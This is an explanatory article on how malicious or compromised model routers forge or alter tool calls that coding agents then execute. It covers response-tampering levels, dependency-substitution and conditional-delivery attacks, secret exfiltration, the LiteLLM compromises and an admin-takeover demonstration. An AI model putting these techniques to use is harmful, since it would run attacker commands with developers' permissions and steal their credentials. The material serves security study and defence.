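# Forged Tool Calls from a Malicious or Proxied Model Endpoint

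## From a model's response to an executed action

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks, such as fixing software or handling email. The model usually runs on servers operated by a company, called the provider. A program on the user's side, called the agent client, sends the task to the model over the internet, reads the response and performs the actions specified in it. Each action is specified as a tool call, which is structured data that names a tool, such as one that runs shell commands, and gives its arguments.

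The client sends its requests to a network address, the endpoint, and treats whatever comes back as the model's response. The endpoint may belong to the provider, or it may be a router (also called a proxy, relay or gateway), an intermediary that reads the request, forwards it to a provider and returns a response. Whoever controls the endpoint or a router can alter the model's tool calls or write new ones. A client that executes a forged call performs the attacker's action with the user's permissions. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers and caught 9 injecting malicious code. They also report that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, so the client cannot verify that a tool call came from the model unaltered.

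### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the shape of their inputs, and the model determines when to call them. The developer's code then runs the requested operations in a loop.

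1. The client sends a request that holds the user's message and a list of tool definitions.
2. The response arrives with one or more tool calls, often some ordinary text, and a field called the stop reason, which here has the value "tool_use".
3. The client runs each tool and packs the output into a result.
4. The client sends a new request with the original messages, the response it received and the results.
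5. The loop repeats from the second step until a response carries some other stop reason, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal.

Because of the fourth step, a forged call enters the conversation history as if the model had made it. The client sends the conversation back each time, and the model's earlier turns come from the client's copy of what it received, including any forged call.

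Anthropic's servers execute web search and a few other tools, and the response only reports what happened. Forged calls do their direct damage through tools that the client executes, which include shell commands, file editing and control of a desktop or browser. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool-use traffic is calls to tools that developers define and run themselves. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats coding agents as the most acute case because their tools run on the developer's machine with the developer's own authority.

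### An honest exchange

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, that is, a project that no longer compiles or passes its automatic checks. The client has already run the build once and has the error message. It sends a request in JSON, a text format made of named fields. Stripped of most of its detail, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "model": "example-model",
  "tools": [{
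    "name": "run_command",
    "description": "Run a shell command in the project folder.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": { "command": { "type": "string" } },
      "required": ["command"]
    }
  }],
  "messages": [
    "Fix the failing build.",
    "Build log: cannot find module 'example-package'."
  ]
}
```

The model has one tool at its disposal here. The part named "input_schema" sets out what a valid call must contain: an object with a field "command", whose value is a string of text. The provider returns:

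```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "The build needs example-package. I will install it."
    },
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "id": "call_01",
      "name": "run_command",
      "input": { "command": "npm install example-package" }
    }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "tool_use"
}
```

The client parses this, finds the tool call, and runs the command. (npm is the standard installer for JavaScript packages.) It then reports back:

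```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
  "content": "added 1 package"
}
```

After the package is installed, the next response might contain a tool call for the client to run the build again, and the one after that might contain a message telling the developer that the build passes.

Before it runs a tool call, a careful client validates the call against the schema. It checks that a tool named "run_command" exists, that the "command" field is present and that the field holds text. This catches malformed calls, such as one with a misspelled tool name or a number where the command should be. Any shell command passes, because every shell command is a string and validation does not check what the call does or who wrote it. A developer can write a tighter schema for a narrow tool, for example one that accepts only the values "build" and "test", but a general shell tool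 is useful because it takes arbitrary commands.

The other fields don't show who wrote the response either. The identifier "call_01" lets the client match a result to its call, but whoever writes the response also writes the identifier. The sentence about installing a package is for the developer to read, and the client does not compare it with the command beneath it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as r = (x, c), where x is the text the developer reads and c is the execution-bearing field, which determines the agent's next action. The client computes exec(c), the execution of c, without first evaluating auth_S(c), which equals 1 only if the model S produced c. It would therefore run any other schema-valid field c′ in the same way. The paper names four widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and Continue, that act on tool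 calls without checking their origin.

Many clients can ask the user to approve a command before it runs, but they also offer a high-autonomy mode that executes tool calls without asking each time.

### The address, the key and the stream

A client sends its requests to a configured address, with a credential that the server checks before accepting them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can set the address with the environment variable ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL and the credential with ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN. Changing ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL can redirect every model request to another machine without any other change to the agent.

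The credential, usually an API key, is a secret string that the client attaches to each request so that the server can identify and bill the client. The client cannot use it to verify the server's identity or any part of the response. When an organisation runs a gateway, the provider's key typically stays on the gateway, and each developer gets a separate gateway credential instead. Anthropic lists this among the reasons to run a gateway, along with being able to track usage, cap spending, log requests and switch providers in one place. Anthropic also states that it does not endorse, maintain or audit third-party gateway products.

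The connection test in Anthropic's setup instructions for Claude Code suggests how little a client needs to accept an endpoint. The developer sends a small request to the gateway. If the gateway returns JSON that begins with a message identifier and includes a "content" field, it is reachable and the credential works. Even an error about an unknown model name counts as a pass, since the gateway must have accepted the credential before it rejected the model. The test is sensible for checking a connection, but any web server that returns JSON of the right shape would also pass it, with or without a model behind it.

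Servers often stream a response, sending it in small pieces over one open connection while the model is still generating. This is why text appears on the screen a few words at a time. A tool call's arguments are also split across many pieces, which the client joins before it parses the call. Streaming doesn't help the client tell who wrote the call, because the pieces carry no mark of origin and a router handles each one before the client does.

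### What transport encryption proves

All of this traffic normally travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current text of the standard, describes a protocol designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. This protection applies only between the two parties to a connection, which limits how much it helps an agent.

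TLS creates a secure channel between two peers. The connection begins with a handshake, in which the server usually presents a certificate containing a public key and signs the handshake with the matching private key. The client checks that the certificate belongs to the address it meant to reach. Both sides then derive shared keys to protect the data that follows. Rescorla lists three properties of the channel: the client knows which server it has reached (authentication), only the two peers can read the data (confidentiality), and nobody can modify the data in transit without detection (integrity). These should hold even against an attacker who controls the entire network between the peers.

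None of the three guarantees covers what a peer does with the data it receives or where it got the data it sends. If the address in the client's settings belongs to a router, a successful handshake proves that the client has reached that router, and the integrity guarantee covers the bytes from the moment the router sends them. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), a standard for signing individual web messages, gives this limit as a reason for the standard: TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity only over a single connection, while the path between a client and an application may consist of several independent connections.

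A router creates such a path by design. It ends the client's TLS session and opens a second one to the provider. According to Xie and colleagues, the router authenticates the caller, picks a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the streamed response and records how many tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) the exchange used. Traffic is encrypted on both connections, but the prompt, the response and every tool input and output exist as plain text inside the router for the duration of the request. A conventional man-in-the-middle attacker has to break the encryption, forge a certificate or hijack a network route to gain this access. The router's operator already has it, because the user made the router one of the two legitimate peers by entering its address.

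The path can also be longer than the client's settings show. In an example from *Your Agent Is Mine*, retold in the commentary *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a developer buys access from a reseller. The reseller uses an aggregator, which sends the request through the routing service OpenRouter to the model's host. Each of them reads the plain text. The developer configured only the reseller and cannot see the rest, yet a dishonest party anywhere in the chain can forge a tool call.

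A direct connection is safer, though perhaps not quite as safe as Luo and colleagues suggest when they say that an agent can only be running the model's own tool call if nobody sits between the two. TLS establishes only that the response came from a machine able to authenticate under the provider's name. The client has to trust everything behind that machine, including any gateway the provider operates and the model's own servers. Trusting the provider is reasonable for most users, but the tool call carries no proof that the model produced it.

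### How this differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, also makes an agent do something its user never wanted, but the attacker does this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, a document or the output of a tool. The client passes the material to the model, and if the attack works, the model follows the hidden instructions and emits a harmful tool call. In the build example, a project file might contain a line that tells AI assistants to install a different package. The model may or may not follow that instruction, and training a model to ignore such text makes the attack harder.

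An attacker who forges a tool call does not need to persuade anyone. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, distinguish the response that the provider produced from the response that the agent consumed, which people usually treat as one. The two are the same on a direct connection, but a router can make them differ, so the model may give a faultless answer that never reaches the agent. In the crudest attack that Fu and colleagues tested, the router discards the provider's response and writes its own from the request and the conversation so far. This method does not require a real response, so the model may not be consulted at all.

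Safety training therefore does not prevent this attack, since it shapes only what the model generates. Luo and colleagues compared the attack with prompt injection on ASB, a benchmark for general-purpose agents. Rewriting a single field in the model's response on its way back misdirected the agent on 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still completed, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. These figures come from one set of attacks on one benchmark, and a stronger injection might narrow the gap, but one would expect rewriting to succeed more often because only prompt injection has to get past the model.

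Prompt injection and forged tool calls also leave different evidence. Injected text is normally in the conversation that the client holds, where a filter or a careful reader might find it. When a router forges a call, the call itself may be the only hostile content in the client's record. The distinction is less clear if the router instead adds instructions to the request that the model reads. This is prompt injection by the router, but the client's record would not show the added text.

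Fu and colleagues argue that existing safeguards, such as lists of permitted commands and review by a second model, assume that the response under inspection is the one the provider produced. This seems too sweeping for some of them, since a rule that forbids a certain command applies no matter who wrote the command. A safeguard that relies on the model's good behaviour, or on the explanation printed next to a tool call, is much weaker, because an attacker at the endpoint also writes the explanation, the stop reason, the identifiers and the stated name of the model. Controlling the endpoint does not give the attacker control of the client's code, the user's rules or the operating system's limits. Both Xie and colleagues and Fu and colleagues assume an honest provider behind the dishonest router, and some remedies depend on that assumption. The harder problem is to determine which safeguards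 still hold without an honest provider, when the attacker controls every byte of the response.

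## How an attacker comes to control the endpoint

To forge a tool call, an attacker needs control of a machine that reads and relays the client's traffic. Some attackers can run a router and wait for customers. Others get malicious code into a legitimate router's software, take over its administrator account, change the address in the client's settings, or operate a second router behind the one the user picked. A hostile provider needs none of these methods because it writes the responses itself.

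### A router the user chose

The operator of a router doesn't have to break into anything because, as Fu and colleagues note, users enter the router's address themselves, for example to cut costs or have a fallback provider. The router may be a hosted service, a program that a company runs on its own servers, or a compatibility layer that a developer configures to reach several providers.

The router's operator can read and rewrite the traffic, and can also pick targets by looking at which customer sent each request and what that customer's agent is working on. Paid routers can be malicious too. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that one of the nine routers that injected malicious code in the study of 428 was a paid service.

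Running a router takes little effort. New API, a free template for doing so, has a Docker image (a bundle that contains a program and everything it needs to run) that has been downloaded 1.25 million times. The image for LiteLLM, which Fu and colleagues call the dominant open-source router, has been downloaded more than 240 million times. These counts overstate the number of routers, since automated systems download the same image repeatedly, but they suggest that agents now commonly reach models through routers. Many routers belong to employers, whose gateway administrators have the same power as any other operator over every developer who uses the router.

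### Malicious code in an honest router

An honest operator can still end up running malicious code. The best-documented example is LiteLLM, a project maintained by the company BerriAI that gives applications a single interface to many model providers. Users install it as a Docker image or as a package from PyPI, the public index of Python software. An attacker who can publish a release under the project's name through either channel gets code onto the machines of everyone who installs that release.

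At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, which often hold API keys, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

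Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, an independent forensic report named after the group behind the attack, found that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so once the package was installed, the code could run without a program loading that module.

People who ran the gateway from the official Docker image were not affected, because that image pins the versions of its components. But some agent frameworks and similar tools automatically install LiteLLM as a dependency without pinning its version, so a developer could have received the malicious release without choosing to use LiteLLM.

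#### How the attackers got in

Accounts differ on how the attackers gained the ability to publish. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame Trivy, a security scanner that the same group had compromised a few days earlier. They explain that the company's automated build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, and that every step of the build could read the publishing credentials. Their "present understanding" is that a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a scan and let the attackers obtain the credentials. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) states the same explanation as fact.

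Boost Security treats it as a working hypothesis. Its researchers read the build logs for a sample of runs between 19 and 24 March, and every sampled run had installed a clean version of Trivy. A developer or another automated job might have downloaded the poisoned version from somewhere else, but the researchers found no direct evidence of this.

Help Net Security instead attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's private one so that an installer fetches the wrong package. This doesn't fit the first-hand accounts, in which the malicious code came out as new versions of LiteLLM's own public package, outside the normal release process and without matching releases on GitHub. The evidence therefore strongly suggests that the attacker uploaded these versions directly with stolen credentials. Trivy is the most likely source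 of those credentials, though nobody has published proof.

#### Whether the code altered responses

The same article cites the incident as an example of how a router can alter tool calls, saying that the malicious code had access to every request and response. That access is plausible for a gateway running 1.82.7, since the code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server. But neither LiteLLM nor Boost Security describes code that changed a response, and GitLab and Fu and colleagues also report only theft. The March compromise shows that an outsider can run code inside a gateway, but it is not a documented case of forged tool calls.

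*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Stolen credentials can also lead to forged calls later if they include a gateway's administrator key.

The attackers also tried to slow the response. They controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, and Boost Security found that this account closed the public warning 61 minutes after a researcher posted it. Of the 334 comments under the warning, 293 were spam from automated accounts. During an attack like this, users can't rely on the project's own pages to find out whether the software is safe.

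#### The second compromise

After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images and, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, let only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, publish. But in the week of the second attack, the team had temporarily widened those permissions so that two engineers could ship daily fixes.

On 21 October 2026, attackers got another malicious version, 1.107.0, onto PyPI and into the official Docker images. LiteLLM reports that this time its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the release, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid. The Docker images had protected gateway operators in March, but in October they carried the malicious version for more than two and a half hours, including under the tag "latest", which many systems download by default.

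According to the company's early account, parts of which it later corrected, the attackers used the GitHub accounts of three engineers. They had apparently taken the login tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. Claude Code can sometimes include a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, and a gateway that logs the response also stores the token. If this account is right, the attackers used one compromised gateway to put malicious code into many others.

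The October code also stole credentials. It searched for login files for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to extract stored keys and model settings from gateway databases. Researchers at the security firm Wiz saw the attackers begin testing stolen cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the theft. A second component kept checking a file on GitHub for the address of further code to download and run. The file was empty when the security firm Socket looked at it that day. If the attackers had added an address, they could have run any code on an infected gateway, including code that rewrites responses.

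### Taking over the administrator account

An attacker who takes over a gateway's administrator account can control the gateway without tampering with a release, because the administrator manages its provider keys, its configuration and the extensions that process its traffic. The takeover affects all of that gateway's users at once, but not users of other gateways.

Obsidian Security, which studies the security of business software, tested whether an attacker could hijack a model's response directly instead of tricking the model. *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how the company chained three flaws to go from the default low-privilege user account to full control of the LiteLLM gateway. The researchers then connected Claude Code to a model through a gateway they had compromised.

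According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers used LiteLLM's callback mechanism, an extension point that runs on every request, to replace the model's response with a forged tool call. They also rewrote the context that a safety check relied on, so that the action appeared to have approval. Antipov (2026), in *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью*, reports that this gave them remote control of the developer's machine. Callbacks don't appear in the gateway's administration pages, so an administrator who looked only there would find nothing wrong.

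The researchers demonstrated this attack on their own systems, and Antipov knew of no use in real attacks when he wrote in June 2026. It is still the clearest evidence that a compromised gateway can take over an agent, because the researchers started with an ordinary account and ended up running a command on the developer's computer.

Researchers have found several other ways to reach the same position. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* and Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026) report two flaws in LiteLLM that the security company Check Point described in October 2026. The table lists them with Obsidian's chain and two other flaws, one from LiteLLM's security notices and one from the vulnerability tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. Each flaw has a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of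 software vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | Access needed | What it allowed | Fixed in version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47101 and CVE-2026-47102 | An ordinary user account | Becoming an administrator | 1.83.14 | Antipov |
| CVE-2026-40217 | An ordinary user account, combined with CVE-2026-47101 | Running code on the gateway's server | 1.83.14 | Antipov |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any user account, even a read-only one | Reading files, replacing the administrator's credentials, running code | 1.83.0 or 1.83.9 (accounts differ) | ITPro |
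| CVE-2026-59823 | Any user account | Sending the gateway's provider keys to the attacker's server | 1.83.9 | ITPro |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Any user account | The same, by routes that existing checks missed | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 | NixOS |
| CVE-2026-48710 | No account, if the gateway met three specific conditions | Reaching protected management functions | 1.84.0 | LiteLLM |

Of Check Point's two findings, CVE-2026-35029 matters more here. Reports on this flaw focus on takeover and stolen files, but someone who can run code on the gateway or lock out its administrators can also do what Obsidian did. LiteLLM stresses that the attacker needs a valid key for the gateway, which rules out a random stranger on the internet. This requirement protects less in a company where every developer has a key, because an attacker needs to steal only one. LiteLLM lists the flaw as fixed in version 1.83.0, but Check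 Point names 1.83.9, so the later version is safer.

CVE-2026-59823 gives the attacker much less control over agents. A user could make the gateway send a request, with the provider's API key attached, to a server the user chose. The attacker could then use the organisation's account with the provider and run up its bill. Nothing in either report suggests that the flaw let one user change the responses that another user received. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives severity scores that reflect the difference, 8.7 out of 10 for CVE-2026-35029 and 5.3 for CVE-2026-59823.

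Many attackers won't need a software flaw. Wiz found that nearly one in ten LiteLLM gateways on the public internet still accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). Criminals are already looking for such gateways. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* records attempts, caught in monitoring, to make gateways send their master keys to an outside server. It doesn't show how often these attempts succeeded.

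### Changing the client's endpoint setting

If the routers on the path are secure, an attacker can try to redirect the client to a different one. In Claude Code, this only requires changing ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which may be set in the developer's environment, a settings file or a file that comes with a project.

The severity depends largely on where the endpoint setting is stored. Someone who can edit files in a developer's home folder can usually run programs there too, and gains little from redirecting the agent. A setting in a project file is more serious, because developers download strangers' projects every day and expect to be able to look at one before any of its code runs.

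Check Point found a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2026-21852) that let a project's settings file redirect requests to an attacker's server by changing ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. When a developer started Claude Code in such a project, affected versions sent requests containing the developer's API key to that server before the developer had answered the prompt asking whether to trust the project. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

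The reported harm was again a stolen key, and the disclosure is not evidence that anyone forged tool calls this way. But the server that receives an agent's requests also answers them, so if a developer then trusted the project and kept working, their agent would have been taking tool calls from the attacker. The fix moves the decision to the trust prompt, which helps only if the developer checks the project's settings before accepting.

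A redirected client may seem to work normally, with the usual quality of responses. The attacker's server can hold a valid certificate for its own address, so the TLS handshake succeeds. It can also forward each request to the real provider, using the developer's own key, and return the genuine answers until the attacker wants to change one. The most reliable sign of redirection is the endpoint address, which few people check after setup.

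An administrator who controls a gateway can do the same to all its users by pointing a model name at another server. The clients' settings do not change, so checking them would not reveal the switch.

### Routers behind the router

The attacker may also be several steps away from the client, in a chain of resellers and aggregators like the one described earlier. An attacker who runs any router in the chain can forge tool calls for clients whose users don't know that router exists.

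An attacker may need only to offer cheap access or leave a server open to get into such a chain. Help Net Security reports that the researchers in the study of 428 routers set up deliberately weak relays as decoys, which later became part of active routing paths. The people whose agents sent traffic through the decoys had presumably configured some other router and could not tell where it sent their requests.

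A chain is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy member, because the response arrives intact only if every router leaves it alone. Suppose that each router has the same probability p of being dishonest, independently of the others. The probability that all n routers in a chain are honest is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, which is close to the share of tested routers that injected malicious code, the probability that a single router is honest is 98%, and the probability that all four routers in a chain are honest is about 92%. The real figures could be quite different, because resellers looking for the cheapest supplier don't choose at random, and one careless choice may make another more likely. The formula does capture the fact that a reputable router at the front can't make up for a dishonest one behind it.

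An honest router in the middle of a chain doesn't correct a forged tool call either. It could block a call that looks dangerous, but like the client, it doesn't receive the provider's original response and so can't compare it with the one it received. Otherwise, it passes the forged call along.

The client connects only to the first router, so it can't see the others. The next router's address is in the first router's configuration. A response could include a list of the routers it had passed through, but a malicious router could falsify that list. Even the first router's operator may know only its direct supplier.

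Sometimes the user doesn't know about the first router either. Many platforms and internal tools for building AI applications include LiteLLM, and TechRadar warns that it may be running in organisations that never installed it as a gateway. A company that buys such a product may think it connects directly to a model, and would have no reason to look for a router to patch.

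## What a hostile endpoint can return, and why the agent accepts it

An attacker who controls the endpoint can send the client anything, but the client acts only on responses it can parse. Within that limit, the attacker can crudely replace the provider's entire genuine response or, more carefully, change a single word in a command.

### Text and actions

Like Luo and colleagues, Fu and colleagues split a response into text and actions. They write it as

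r = (text, actions)

and describe tampering as a function, ρ. On each turn of the agent loop, the client sends a request q along with the conversation history h. The provider returns r, and the router delivers

r̃ = ρ(q, h, r)

If the router is honest, r̃ equals r. A dishonest router reads the request, the history and r, so it can make r̃ depend on all three. The attacker can therefore tailor a forged call to the developer's task.

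The router usually has to change the actions in a response to change what the client does. Luo and colleagues call this structural tampering, and they list swapping a tool's name, rewriting its arguments, adding a call and altering the stop reason. Altering the stop reason can keep the loop running after the model has finished. Semantic tampering changes a value that some agents act on, such as a label or a score. For example, an agent that sorts job applications might reject a candidate because the router changed one label.

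A refusal from the model doesn't stop the attacker either. When a model declines a request, its response contains a refusal in the text and no tool calls. The router can delete the refusal, add a tool call and change the stop reason to match.

### How much of the response changes

Fu and colleagues define four levels of tampering, L1 to L4. In the formulas below, a⁺ is the tool call the attacker wants the client to run.

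In response substitution (L1), the router discards the provider's response and delivers only the attacker's call, without any text:

ρ₁(q, h, r) = (empty, a⁺)

In response append (L2), the router keeps the whole response and puts the attacker's call after the genuine ones. The symbol ‖ means "followed by":

ρ₂(q, h, r) = (text, actions ‖ a⁺)

In polished injection (L3), the router inserts the attacker's call and has a language model rewrite the text to match it. If φ is the step that inserts the call and ψ is the step that rewrites the text, then

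ρ₃(q, h, r) = (ψ(text, φ(actions)), φ(actions))

At L4, a model regenerates the whole response with the forged call included, so there is no boundary between original and altered passages for a reviewer to find.

An attacker can also change one argument of a genuine call and leave the text unchanged. Fu and colleagues don't treat this as a separate level, but Luo and colleagues' attack works by changing a single field. The table applies the variants to the build-fixing exchange, where the genuine call was to install example-package. Words in capitals stand for the attacker's content.

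| Variant | Text the developer reads | Commands the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Honest response | "The build needs example-package. I will install it." | `npm install example-package` |
| Substitution (L1) | None | `PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND` |
| Append (L2) | Unchanged | `npm install example-package`, then `PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND` |
| One argument changed | Unchanged | `npm install PLACEHOLDER-PACKAGE` |
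| One argument changed and text rewritten to match (as in L3) | "The build needs PLACEHOLDER-PACKAGE. I will install it." | `npm install PLACEHOLDER-PACKAGE` |

Substitution is the easiest to notice, since the developer sees a command with no explanation and the package isn't installed on that turn. The model can issue the install call again on the next turn, though, so the task may only take one step longer. Appending a call lets the genuine installation run and the build succeed, but the text doesn't explain the second command. An extra call isn't suspicious in itself, because a response can contain several tool calls.

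Changing one argument keeps the number of calls the same, but the command no longer matches the explanation, and the build may still fail without the package it needs. Rewriting the text removes the mismatch but requires an extra model call. In the version Luo and colleagues built, the relay sends the altered draft back to the same model under the user's own key, keeps the forged fields fixed and lets the model reword everything else, so the finished response has the model's usual style. However, example-package still appears in the example's build log, which the client produced itself, so a reviewer who compared the command with the log could spot the change.

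Luo and colleagues define a successful attack by two conditions. Writing r′ for the altered response and c′ for its action field, they require

exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

The first condition means the agent does something other than what the model's output specified, and the second means everything the developer inspects afterwards looks much the same. A demonstration used Claude Code on a one-line fix to Django, a framework for building websites. The model's edit kept a safeguard that stops untrusted input from running as code on a web page. The relay changed one return statement so that the safeguard no longer applied, Claude Code applied the altered edit, and the unit tests passed.

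As this case suggests, a forged call need not contain a dangerous command. Fu and colleagues wrote 400 forged calls for their experiments, of which 277 run a shell command, 74 create a file and 49 edit an existing file. They divided the calls equally among four aims: running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and compromising the software that a project depends on. The equal split makes the aims easy to compare, but it is not evidence of what real attackers prefer. Each call comes with a sentence that presents it as routine work. For example, one call creates a file with a timing flaw, and the accompanying sentence describes a simple cache that avoids overwriting existing entries.

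### Attack classes

Levels L1 to L4 describe how the router alters a response. Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal. They define two core classes, payload injection (AC-1) and secret exfiltration (AC-2), and two variants of payload injection that are harder to detect.

In payload injection, the router rewrites a tool call so that the client runs something the attacker chose. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, gives as a textbook case a command that downloads an installation script. The router replaces only the web address, so the tool's name and the structure of its arguments stay the same. A client that allows downloads only from listed domains could still block this call.

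Dependency-targeted injection (AC-1.a) avoids that obstacle. The router replaces the package name in an installation command with that of a malicious package the attacker has already published, as in the fourth row of the table. The two names may differ by a single letter. The client still downloads from the usual public index, so a rule that checks only the domain doesn't block the download. The package also remains on the developer's machine after the developer stops using the router.

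With conditional delivery (AC-1.b), the router tampers only when some condition holds. Xie and colleagues give the name of a tool, a keyword and the number of requests so far as examples. If T stands for the condition and z for whatever the router remembers about earlier traffic, the router delivers

r̃ = ρ(q, h, r) if T(q, h, z) is true, and r̃ = r otherwise

If a router tampers only when a request meets some condition, a tester whose requests never meet it can't catch the router, however many they send. By contrast, if a router tampered at random with a share p of its responses, n independent test requests would catch it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. The attacker can also use the condition to choose victims, for example by forging calls only in sessions in high-autonomy mode.

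Secret exfiltration requires no change to the response, so r̃ = r on every turn. The router searches the traffic for text in the formats of API keys, cloud credentials and private keys, and sends copies to the attacker. These secrets can enter the traffic without anyone typing them. For example, if the agent reads a configuration file that contains a password, the client includes the file's contents in its next request. Response integrity would not help, because the client receives exactly what the provider sent.

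Xie and colleagues point out that all four attacks depend on the router's access to plaintext. An attacker can also combine them, since a forged call can fetch a secret the agent would never have read on its own.

### Why the client's checks pass

Suppose that the router appends a call to the response in the build example. The client receives this:

```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
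      "text": "The build needs example-package. I will install it."
    },
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "id": "call_01",
      "name": "run_command",
      "input": { "command": "npm install example-package" }
    },
    {
      "type": "tool_use",
      "id": "call_02",
      "name": "run_command",
      "input": { "command": "PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND" }
    }
  ],
  "stop_reason": "tool_use"
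}
```

A client that follows Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers, runs both commands.

The response must be valid JSON with the fields the client expects. A router routinely reads and writes this format, so it can easily produce a response that the client can parse.

The client then looks up the run_command tool and finds it. The attacker did not need to guess the name, because the client sends its list of tools to the endpoint with every request.

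That list also contains the schema for each tool, so the attacker knows exactly what format a forged call must follow. "PLACEHOLDER-COMMAND" is a string, as the schema requires. If a forged call lacks a required argument, the client can return an error that names the argument so that the model can correct the call. The endpoint receives that error first, so the attacker can use it to fix the forged call.

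The identifier, call_02, passes too, since it only has to be different from call_01.

Many developers don't write these checks themselves. Anthropic supplies a tool runner, ready-made code that executes tools automatically and provides "type safety and validation", both of which check the form of a call.

Some clients then apply rules about what a call may do. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and finds large differences in this part of the client. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, has only limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines policy rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox. Such controls can stop a forged call if they forbid its action, but they treat an allowed action the same way whether the model or the attacker requested it.

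A client can also compare a response with its own request. If the request includes a setting that disables tools, any tool call in the response violates it. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, found that four of 20 relays returned tool calls despite this setting in a first round of tests, though none did in a second. They did not run the calls, and they do not accuse any provider of malice. A client that enforced the setting itself would reject all such calls without needing to know who wrote them. However, few coding agents could work with tools disabled, so this check covers only a narrow case.

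None of these checks tests who wrote the tool call. Asking the model to repeat a secret phrase from the request in every call would not fix this, because the router reads the request and could copy the phrase into a forged call. The same is true of any secret that the client sends through the router in plain text. A working test needs something that the provider can produce and the router cannot, such as a digital signature made with a key that the router never holds.

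The checks don't test purpose either, because whether a command helps to fix the build is a question of judgment.

The argument about the secret phrase follows from the router's position alone, but researchers have tested the broader claim that clients accept forged calls. Liu and colleagues built a research proxy, Mine, that implements all four attack classes against four public agent frameworks, none of which checked response integrity. Fu and colleagues sent forged calls to four widely used coding agents and found that the agents' own checks denied none of them.

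### What the attacker learns from each result

After the client runs the two commands in the example, its next request contains both results:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "call_01",
    "content": "added 1 package"
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "call_02",
    "content": "PLACEHOLDER-OUTPUT"
  }
]
```

The client normally sends the output of each tool call back to the endpoint, so the attacker can read the output of a forged call and use it to choose the next one. If the first call listed the files in a folder, the second could read one of those files. The developer's machine doesn't have to contact any other server for this.

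The attacker also learns from the agent's legitimate work. A coding agent fixing a build reads source files, settings and error messages, and the client sends all of them to the endpoint. By the time the attacker forges a call, they may know the project's layout, the tools on the machine and what the developer would expect to see next.

Luo and colleagues describe an attack that uses this information over several turns. The attacker divides a goal into ordered steps. On each turn, the relay forwards the model's response unchanged if it already advances the current step, and edits it otherwise. The relay saves useful results, such as a file's location, for later turns. After the last step, it passes everything through unchanged. Such an attack might need very few forged calls, because the agent carries out much of it without them.

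This is a design, and Luo and colleagues report no separate measurement of how well it works. The experiments by Fu and colleagues don't measure this either, since each run contained exactly one forged call, at a randomly chosen turn. The endpoint does receive feedback, because the agent loop sends it every tool result. It is less certain how reliably an attacker could steer a long session, because an agent's work varies from run to run and a chain of forged calls gives the developer more chances to notice something.

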